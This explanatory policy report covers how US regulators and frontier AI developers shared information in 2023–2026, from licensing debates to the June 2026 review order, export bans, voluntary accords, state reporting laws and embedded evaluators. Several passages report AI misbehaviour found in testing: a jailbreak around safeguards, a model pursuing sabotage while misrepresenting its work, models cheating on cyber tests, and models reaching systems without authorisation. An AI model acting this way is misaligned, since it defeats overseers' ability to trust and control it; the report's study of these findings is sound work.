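# Information sharing between AI regulators and licensed developers, and its effects on competition

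## What an AI licence is and what regulators and developers tell each other

Policy writers use the term "frontier developers" for the handful of companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and search programs for security flaws, and several of these abilities could also help attackers. Governments have therefore begun to ask frontier developers what their models can do and what flaws they have found, often before a model goes on sale. Some legislators want to go further and require companies to get a licence, or official permission, before they develop or release a model.

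An AI developer knows more about its model than the regulator does, which economists call an information asymmetry. The developer has trained the model and tested it for months, while the regulator sees it late and from outside. Regulators cannot easily fix this by hiring, because most machine learning experts work in industry and universities. Smith (2024), of the policy research organisation RAND, observed in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that the US federal government lacks this expertise. The regulator therefore has to ask the developer for information, which gives the developer influence. The developer largely decides which tests to run, how to describe the results and which risks to raise first. Smith also noted that even leading developers discover safety problems and new abilities after release, so a regulator can be misinformed even when the developer is fully candid.

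### Disclosure, registration, licence and de facto licence

The easiest way to tell the possible rules apart is to ask what happens to a company that does nothing.

Under a disclosure rule, a company can sell its model without anyone's approval, but it must report certain facts to the government or the public and may face a penalty if it doesn't. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 worked this way. It required companies whose systems could threaten national security to share their safety test results with the federal government, as Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, explained in the Star Tribune's *How much regulation of AI is too much?* (2023).

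A registration rule makes it illegal for a company to operate until it files a form telling officials who it is and what it is building. In the pure case, officials cannot refuse a complete and truthful form. Governments often add other requirements, so a rule's name does not settle whether it is registration or licensing. The US Federal Select Agent Program requires most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins to register, but it also subjects them to handling rules, security assessments and inspections. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) on how governments might supervise the most capable models, lists the programme among cases where the state requires approval during development.

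Under a licensing system, a company may not release a model until it has permission. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would create such a system, though its drafters called it evaluation. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would bar companies from deploying a model until it met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, and would fine them $1 million for each day they operated one without clearance. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations).

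A de facto licence is approval that no statute requires but that companies cannot in practice do without, because officials have other ways to make trouble for them or because customers avoid models that nobody has reviewed. Commentators disagree about whether the American reviews of 2026 amount to one. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may volunteer a new model for up to 30 days of government examination before they release it to trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to a powerful model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement stops short of formal licensing. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the order disclaims any licensing regime, but says its criteria for designating models might affect who competes well. By October, Conner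 (2026) disagreed in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, calling the arrangement de facto licensing.

### Licensing the company or the model

Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that a government can license either an activity or an entity. Drug regulators approve the product, so each new medicine needs its own tests before sale. Banking supervisors approve the company and can withdraw their permission later. Licensing each AI model would give the regulator many test results at once before every release, while licensing the developer would give it steadier information about the developer's security and internal controls. Licensing developers would also create a standing list of approved firms.

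A government could require separate licences for training and deploying a model. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single licence before training begins, with conditions on everything that follows. Or it could license only deployment, and refuse a licence if the company had trained the model carelessly. The argument for regulating models before release is that thieves can steal a model before it is sold. Anderljung and colleagues added that companies use some models internally, and a rule about sales would not cover those.

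### What each side knows that the other needs

Capability information is knowledge of what a model can do, including dangerous abilities, and of how well its safeguards work. For example, a test might find that a model can talk an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. Both findings are capability information. They also need to be compared with what people could do without the model, since Anderljung and colleagues would count an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk.

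Vulnerability information is knowledge of a flaw that an attacker could use. The flaw may be in the AI model itself, such as a wording that gets it to answer a question it normally refuses. It may also be in other software that a model has examined, as when a developer's model reads the code of a popular web server and finds a bug that lets intruders in. A developer can fix its own model, but the web server's owner can't fix the bug until they hear about it. Until the fix is released, each additional person who knows about the bug could leak it. Security researchers customarily keep such flaws secret while the affected company prepares a patch. Capability information has no comparable point at which it stops being sensitive.

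Developers send regulators test results, accident reports and accounts of how they guard their models. Regulators also send information to developers. Nextgov reported that under the 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill, developers who took part in evaluations would receive feedback at the end. The 2026 order provides for a clearinghouse, a central office that collects information on AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. The Congressional Research Service thought that participating companies might work more closely on security with defence and civilian agencies. In a memorandum issued three days after the order, the president directed national security officials to help industry protect its data centres, which could include sharing intelligence and testing jointly.

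Governments know some things that developers could not find out for themselves. The clearest case is nuclear weapons secrets, which a company's own engineers would struggle to recognise because they have never been allowed to see them. The Department of Energy is responsible for these secrets, and Smith suggested that its experience with them could make it easier to test whether a model reveals any.

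The exchange carries risks for both regulators and developers. The Congressional Research Service warned that a federal store of model details and threat data would be a target for attackers, and a company that takes part may face more probing questions about its training data and its model's design. Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to collect only what they clearly need and to show it to few people. The exchange also affects competition, because a warning that a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal models is valuable to the company that receives it, and a developer outside the exchange may not hear it in time.

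### The licensing debate of 2023 and early 2024

AI licensing gained wide public attention on 16 May 2023, when a US Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, together with Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Altman asked for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. He also wanted tests that models must pass before deployment, and independent audits. He said the computing power used in training would be the easiest threshold, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents. He intended the scheme for future systems, not the models of 2023.

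Marcus proposed a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's for medicines, in which the developer would have to show that benefits outweigh harms. He wanted the agency to keep monitoring products after release and have the power to recall them. Montgomery saw no need for a new agency and favoured rules for particular uses of AI, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

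At the same hearing, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and he warned against burdens that his company could carry but a smaller one could not. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, however, Altman saw benefits as well as dangers, because the government has fewer companies to watch if fewer are at the leading edge. That argument for a small market is in tension with his wish to spare newcomers. Marcus raised the risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its own regulation to serve its interests rather than the public's. He feared rules that achieved nothing except to "keep out the little players".

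Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, told the witnesses that if the agency lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". Earlier, Senator John Kennedy had asked Altman whether anyone was qualified to administer the rules Altman was proposing, and Altman had offered to send recommendations.

The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed in July. Its contributors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. They asked for safety standards, registration and reporting to keep regulators informed, and a means of enforcement. Licensing was one option among several, and they thought it justified only where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought it was possibly excessive for the models of that year. They also conceded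 much of the case against licensing. They wrote that a regulator with too little expertise risks capture because developers know more than it does, and that even an expert regulator can add to the power of incumbents, the companies already established when a rule takes effect. Among other remedies, they suggested subsidies for smaller developers and a waiting period before former regulators go to work for the companies they supervised.

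Senator Hawley told the May hearing that regulated interests usually end up controlling their agencies, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. By September he and Senator Blumenthal were proposing both lawsuits and a licensing body. Under the framework that Blumenthal's office published, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, if they maintained risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules to guard against capture. The body would also run a public database of models and serious incidents, so that researchers could check some of what companies had told officials.

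In his November 2023 essay, Wu argued that early regulation creates a barrier to entry, a cost or rule that a new competitor must overcome before it can sell. Established companies can spend millions of dollars on lawyers and experts, but start-ups usually cannot. He added that it might be no coincidence that the largest technology companies and their partners were the strongest advocates of regulation. This is only suggestive, because a company that fears accidents and a company that fears rivals would give the Senate much the same testimony. Wu also suggested that language models might turn out to be a passing craze, which now looks unlikely.

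Others objected to requirements much lighter than a licence. In the same month Axios reported on a letter in which the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, together with Meta, Hugging Face and other companies, attacked the reporting duties in Biden's order as a threat to "the next generation of AI innovation". Meta was a large company, but it had built its strategy on models that anyone could download, and the signatories feared for that business model.

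The fullest case against licences came from Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he described a licence as first of all "an act of exclusion". Broadcasters had accepted duties to the public in return for their licences, and over the years the industry got those duties weakened or removed while keeping the licences. Wheeler also doubted that anyone could enforce an AI licence while capable models were free to download. Under him, the FCC had shut down a pirate radio station run from a Brooklyn attic with a laptop and a transmitter. He supported the proposed new agency and standards but not the licence, and wanted the standards to apply to every provider, large or small.

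Wheeler's comparison of AI licensing with broadcast licensing is weakest on how many licences a regulator can issue. The FCC had to ration permits because two stations cannot use one frequency in the same place, and Wheeler granted that AI algorithms are not scarce in that way. An AI regulator could license every applicant that meets its requirements, so any exclusion would come from the cost of meeting them. His account of how licensees shed their duties applies more easily to AI, although scarcity also helped make broadcasters rich enough to lobby.

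### Two claims and the evidence for each

Supporters of information sharing claim that it makes AI safer. Good evidence would be a case in which a developer learned something new from a regulator's test or warning and then changed the model, strengthened a safeguard or delayed release. Figures showing that software makers fixed flaws sooner because of information sharing would also help. The number of models reviewed would not, because a review can end without any changes. The claim would be weaker if officials mostly confirmed what developers had already found, or if secrets leaked from government files to attackers.

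Critics claim that the sharing entrenches incumbents, and both sides could be right. A market with few companies is weak evidence for this, since Axios was already reporting in 2023 that only the biggest firms could afford the computing power to train powerful models. Stronger evidence would be rules that copy what approved companies already do, or warnings and early access that reach those companies but not equally capable rivals. A drop in new developers after a rule takes effect would also be stronger evidence, if similar markets without the rule had no such drop. The claim would be weaker if newcomers got through review about as quickly and cheaply as incumbents, or if regulators ruled against the companies they depend on for information.

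## How the United States reviews AI models before release

Before 2026, American officials examined unreleased models only when the company agreed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service noted that these agreements left out some frontier developers and did not provide for making the test results public.

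In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, it reportedly found thousands of serious flaws in large technology companies' software, and Anthropic postponed the public release to help the companies fix them. The White House prepared an executive order on reviewing such models. President Trump reportedly abandoned one version in May, fearing that it would slow American companies down, and signed another on 2 June. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, called the cut "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

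### What the June order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The review starts with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must maintain the benchmark and choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that specialises in codes and computer networks, decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. Because only cyber ability counts, a model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking. The threshold is also secret,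 according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company that officials have not briefed therefore cannot know in advance whether its model is covered.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify. If it would, the developer can offer it for a review of up to 30 days. This review period comes before trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long they may have it before everyone else does. Press accounts often describe the period as 30 days before release, which wrongly suggests a public launch on day 31. Sacks's point about delay holds only if a developer would have spent the review period preparing its launch anyway.

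The government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another part of the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need access to these models. The order contains no criteria for choosing among applicants.

Officials get access on "appropriate" terms covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to a framework that officials would write later. If an agency broke those terms, the developer would need a contract or another law to sue, because under section 5 the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

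Section 3 ends with a clause providing that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause stops officials from using section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it does not affect any powers they hold under other laws, including export controls.

Developers that take part give officials access to the model itself, so officials can run their own tests on it. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for declining. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out or if 30 days proved too short to find the risks.

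### The ban on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls banned foreigners from using the models, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described as essentially forcing Anthropic to withdraw them from the market. A company that sells access over the internet cannot easily verify every user's nationality, so it may have to cut off all users to comply with such a ban.

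The law firm Steptoe traced the ban to a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak had led the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. That is modest evidence of danger, because people who defend computer systems also routinely look for flaws in code. Officials may have known more than they told the public. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February over whether to label it a "supply chain risk", which gave outsiders a reason to suspect hostility.

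Anthropic got the models back on the market after it built a new safety filter and the Commerce Department's AI laboratory tested the filter. The technology site Noqta dates the lifting of the controls to 1 July, which fits the nineteen-day shutdown described in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), an essay by a consultant on AI policy. De Mooy pointed out that Anthropic's customers had learned without warning that officials could switch off an important supplier, under unpublished criteria and with no defined route to reinstatement.

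Anthropic had to show officials how its new safeguard worked to get the export controls lifted, although the controls themselves did not require it to fill in a form or hand over test results. If it had refused, its newest models would have stayed unavailable for as long as the department chose, unless a court intervened.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still off the market, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked the company to limit the launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it gave the model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. Steptoe noted that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. According to Tom's Guide's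 *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch*, officials would reportedly approve each customer individually.

OpenAI was openly reluctant. Altman announced the limited preview on social media as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. In its official statement, reported by The National (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It also said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reported that Anthropic was doing the same.

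The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, ran further tests on GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer the center's questions. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

A White House official rejected Axios's description. "No such permission is required or granted", the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official described all testing and meetings as voluntary and cited the licensing clause in the June order.

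A thirteen-day delay may be costly for a developer. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted on his blog, Ball argued that a frontier model earns its best profits in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and prices fall, so each week of delay noticeably reduces the money available for the next model. He added that nobody builds $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies.

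OpenAI said it had shown the government its launch plans and the models' capabilities beforehand, and had told officials which organisations would take part in the preview. No rule required it to disclose any of this. Officials had not announced a penalty for refusing, but OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose its two best models two weeks earlier.

Google also gave the government a model before release, 3.5 Flash Cyber, it said on 21 July, and it described no restriction on the launch (Fortune, 2026). The government also became involved in choosing who could use powerful models early. Anthropic had run its own early-access scheme for Mythos, Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar one called Daybreak. CNBC reported in mid-July that both companies now needed government approval for their partner lists, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White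 House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. De Mooy estimated that about 100 organisations had access by early August, and officials had published no criteria for joining them.

### The unpublished August framework

The June order gave officials until 1 August to design the framework that would replace these improvised arrangements. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House briefed a group of invited companies that also included Meta and Nvidia.

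Officials decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will see the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions. The order required the benchmark to be kept secret, but it did not classify the framework or require anyone to release it. An official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them".

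Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from unnamed sources. They said it covers closed-source models, meaning those whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art abilities" or "national security risks", according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. If their description is right, the framework differs from the June order, which includes a test of cyber ability and does not distinguish between closed and open models.

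Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan noted that this would exempt the Chinese models that US officials worry about most. It could also spare some smaller American developers a review, although some of them fear customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. Testers therefore see nearly the same product that customers will get, but they see it late, when a developer has little time to fix a serious problem and may already have used the model internally for months. Under another reported term, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access during the 30 days, and Nolan read the sources as saying that the company's own employees could make only limited use of it. Officials from several agencies share the review work.

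A company can still decline to take part without a stated penalty. Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the briefing would not volunteer because they knew too little about what they were agreeing to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies have read it.

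De Mooy accepted that governments may reasonably review models that could be used for hacking. But she pointed out that the United States had for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies could work out their own obligations even though officials kept their methods of assessment secret. She also found that the handling of GPT-5.6 had left basic matters unsettled, including when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when time runs out. She proposed letting a developer release its model at the end of the period unless officials identify a legal power to stop it and explain why they are using it.

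The administration had still not released the framework by 13 October, when Conner listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions. He also asked whether it prevents companies from sharing their models with foreign governments, which matters because Britain and other allies have their own testing institutes.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day.

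The signatories agreed to monitor what their models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. The monitoring covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cybersecurity, so it is broader than the June order. The companies must also try to stop their models from breaking into other people's systems, which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done or come close to doing during tests that year. An internal team at each company will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them again. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

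These reports stay within the company, and none of the four layers that Mascellino describes requires a signatory to send its findings to the government or publish them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no way of enforcing the promises. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open the possibility that laws might one day make the measures mandatory. Wheeler, the former FCC chairman who had argued against AI licences in 2024, objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies were free to decide how far their own oversight would reach.

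Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan's *Trump's AI task force starts work* (2026).

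The task force has come closer than the accord to demanding information. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and its leaders warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes. Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary and one of the vice-chairs, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Without a new rule, officials can act against a company that stays silent only under the powers they already have.

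On 3 December the task force met the six companies again and agreed deadlines for the September promises. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and, in White House wording reported by Reuters, "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

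The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word to hire an auditor by 31 December, but they do less to ensure that the audit is useful. The companies will write the audit standards themselves, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor. As Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, the companies also did not agree on when the auditors must finish. The pledges remained voluntary, and a company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment and the displeasure of an administration that can hurt it in other ways.

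### Whether this is a de facto licence

When Trump signed the June order, Ball argued that its voluntary testing programme would work as an involuntary licensing regime. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right, because officials had taken Fable away from the public and then limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies. His main complaint was that nobody knew how to qualify, since even the administration did not seem to know which safety measures would make it comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

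Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that the administration's steps together gave the president control over the standards for a model, its early users and its release date, though no single step amounted to licensing. He thought the Anthropic ban was an implicit threat to every later developer, but conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime", so the description does not come only from Trump's political opponents.

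The White House's denial is technically accurate about GPT-5.6, because OpenAI received a request and nobody has reported an order compelling it to comply. The denial is much less accurate about Anthropic, which did not control when its models returned to the market. Anthropic had released Fable and wanted to keep selling it, but the Commerce Department made that impossible, and the models came back only after the department had tested a new safeguard.

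OpenAI's motives matter too, because a company might agree to a delay out of concern about its model. Conner inferred that OpenAI was afraid of being treated like Anthropic. OpenAI's statement gives his inference some support. If a limited preview was the strongest path to broad availability, the company thought that launching against the government's wishes would leave it with fewer customers or make it wait longer for them. Government approval with that much effect on a launch is close to a de facto licence.

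The evidence covers a short period and a few companies. The two clearest events took place between 12 June and 9 July, before the framework existed, and involved models with exceptional cyber abilities. Google's July release had no reported restrictions. If the accounts of the framework are right, developers of open-weight models do not need approval. No reported case involves a developer that refused a review and launched anyway, which would be the best test of whether approval is optional. From what is known, the term fits the treatment of the most capable closed models in the summer of 2026, but it is unproven for the rest of the industry and for the months since.

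Ordinary licensing is bearable for companies partly because they can read the conditions, submit an application and appeal against a refusal. De Mooy found no comparable rights in the American reviews. She wanted officials to give a developer written reasons, a specified way out of any restriction and an appeal to a different authority.

### What the government can legally compel

The president cannot create a licensing system by executive order alone. An order can direct federal agencies to use powers Congress has already given them, but it cannot impose new duties or penalties on private companies unless a law authorizes them. De Mooy concluded that the government has no statutory power to make developers hand over their models under the June order. She mentioned one exception, the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. The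 administration has not announced that it is using that Act for the reviews.

Officials did use export control. Congress has authorised the Commerce Department to restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, and the department can do so without going through the June order's review. The power is badly suited to licensing in one respect, because it covers foreigners' access and gives officials no general right to inspect a model that a company sells only to Americans. But frontier developers depend on customers around the world, so losing foreign customers is a serious threat even if a company could keep serving Americans. Officials can then make tests a condition of lifting a ban, and so get information they have no direct power to demand.

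Conner argued that Congress had not explicitly authorized the administration's actions as a whole. He proposed that Congress let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the restriction is disclosed, courts can review it and Congress can overturn it. The Congressional Research Service wrote that legislators could keep the voluntary approach or require testing of some models before release. Several bills would require testing, including the MONITOR Act, which would make approval a legal requirement. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that agreement on AI legislation remained elusive, and by early December Congress had passed none of these bills.

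## What regulators learn about capabilities, and whether it makes models safer

No federal law requires tests, so American officials mostly learn about a new model from what its developer agrees to show them. That information makes the model safer only if officials learn of a danger, someone has the authority to act on it, the developer changes something, and the change lowers the risk. Any of these steps can fail. A test may miss the danger, or officials may find it but only have the power to ask for a fix. A developer may also fix the exact weakness that testers showed it and leave a similar one open.

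### What government testers can see

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested GPT-5.6, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) both work directly on models that developers lend them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to demand a model and relies on the companies' goodwill. They thought its access was already under threat.

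Testers with this kind of access, unlike ordinary customers, can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so that a refusal doesn't hide what the model can do. Sometimes they can also read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. AISI used this access to study cases where a model carried on with sabotage it had been reasoning about earlier. In 65% of those cases, the reasoning of Anthropic's Mythos Preview didn't match how it presented its work, compared with 5–8% for two other Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A tester who saw only the finished work could easily have missed the mismatch.

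Some of this testing happens before release. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports tests of an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 and two other Anthropic models for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals or take actions that the developer did not intend. Misalignment is harder to test for than ability, because a single success shows that a model can break into a network, but no number of well-behaved runs proves that it will behave well in the next one.

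Ability tests can mislead too. When AISI reviewed a set of its cyber tests, it found that every model had sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less. If testers don't notice the cheating, they may credit a model with a skill it hasn't shown.

### What developers have to report under state law

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer runs the company, so some proposals rely on written reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes that developers report safety-critical information to government, others in the industry and civil society. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require some reporting without requiring a licence.

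California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of the risks they see in using their models internally.

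Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to tell that office about a critical safety incident. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests, but the office must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed with SB 315. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists both the New York and Illinois laws among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

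According to the Carnegie report, under SB 53 the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then check what the companies report. This lets a state learn about AI risks before committing to detailed rules that may soon be out of date.

Checking is the harder part, because a company that writes its own framework also chooses what to measure. The Carnegie report concluded that California would need stronger arrangements for evaluating models and for getting enough information about serious incidents. It also left open how much detail a framework should contain and how officials should sort incident reports.

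SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, along with certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. A model's failed attack on other people's software would probably not count.

Incident reports also depend on the company noticing the incident. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet during cybersecurity tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude itself then reviewed. No regulator could have done this search from outside. It found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection live.

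Even if a report alarms officials, SB 53 does not let the state stop a release because the risks look too high. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a missing report or a developer's failure to keep a commitment in its framework.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

A third way to learn about models is to place independent evaluators inside the company to test models or check safety practices. The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has done the most of this work in public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company provided its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public version that disclosed only the secrets the companies had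 approved.

METR designed this exercise to assess each company at regular intervals instead of each model at release, so it also covers models that a company uses only internally.

Anthropic went further in October by giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In September, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had said that Anthropic could remove information that was security-sensitive, legally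 privileged or proprietary, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets out the terms, under which each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

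METR's first results from its new access show how much redaction can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

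A year earlier, in a review of another Anthropic report, METR (2025) had judged the company's redactions justified on balance. The two cases involve different subjects, so they don't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive. In the later case, though, outsiders have to trust METR on the most important steps in its reasoning. A regulator that wanted to rely on that assessment would need to see the unredacted version or repeat the work.

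METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July had been low. It also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

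That last finding appeared 16 weeks after the date it described. A warning that a threshold has been crossed is much more useful while the company is still deciding what to do with the model. METR also has no authority to act on a disagreement beyond publishing it, and unless a government takes it up, Anthropic decides whether to respond.

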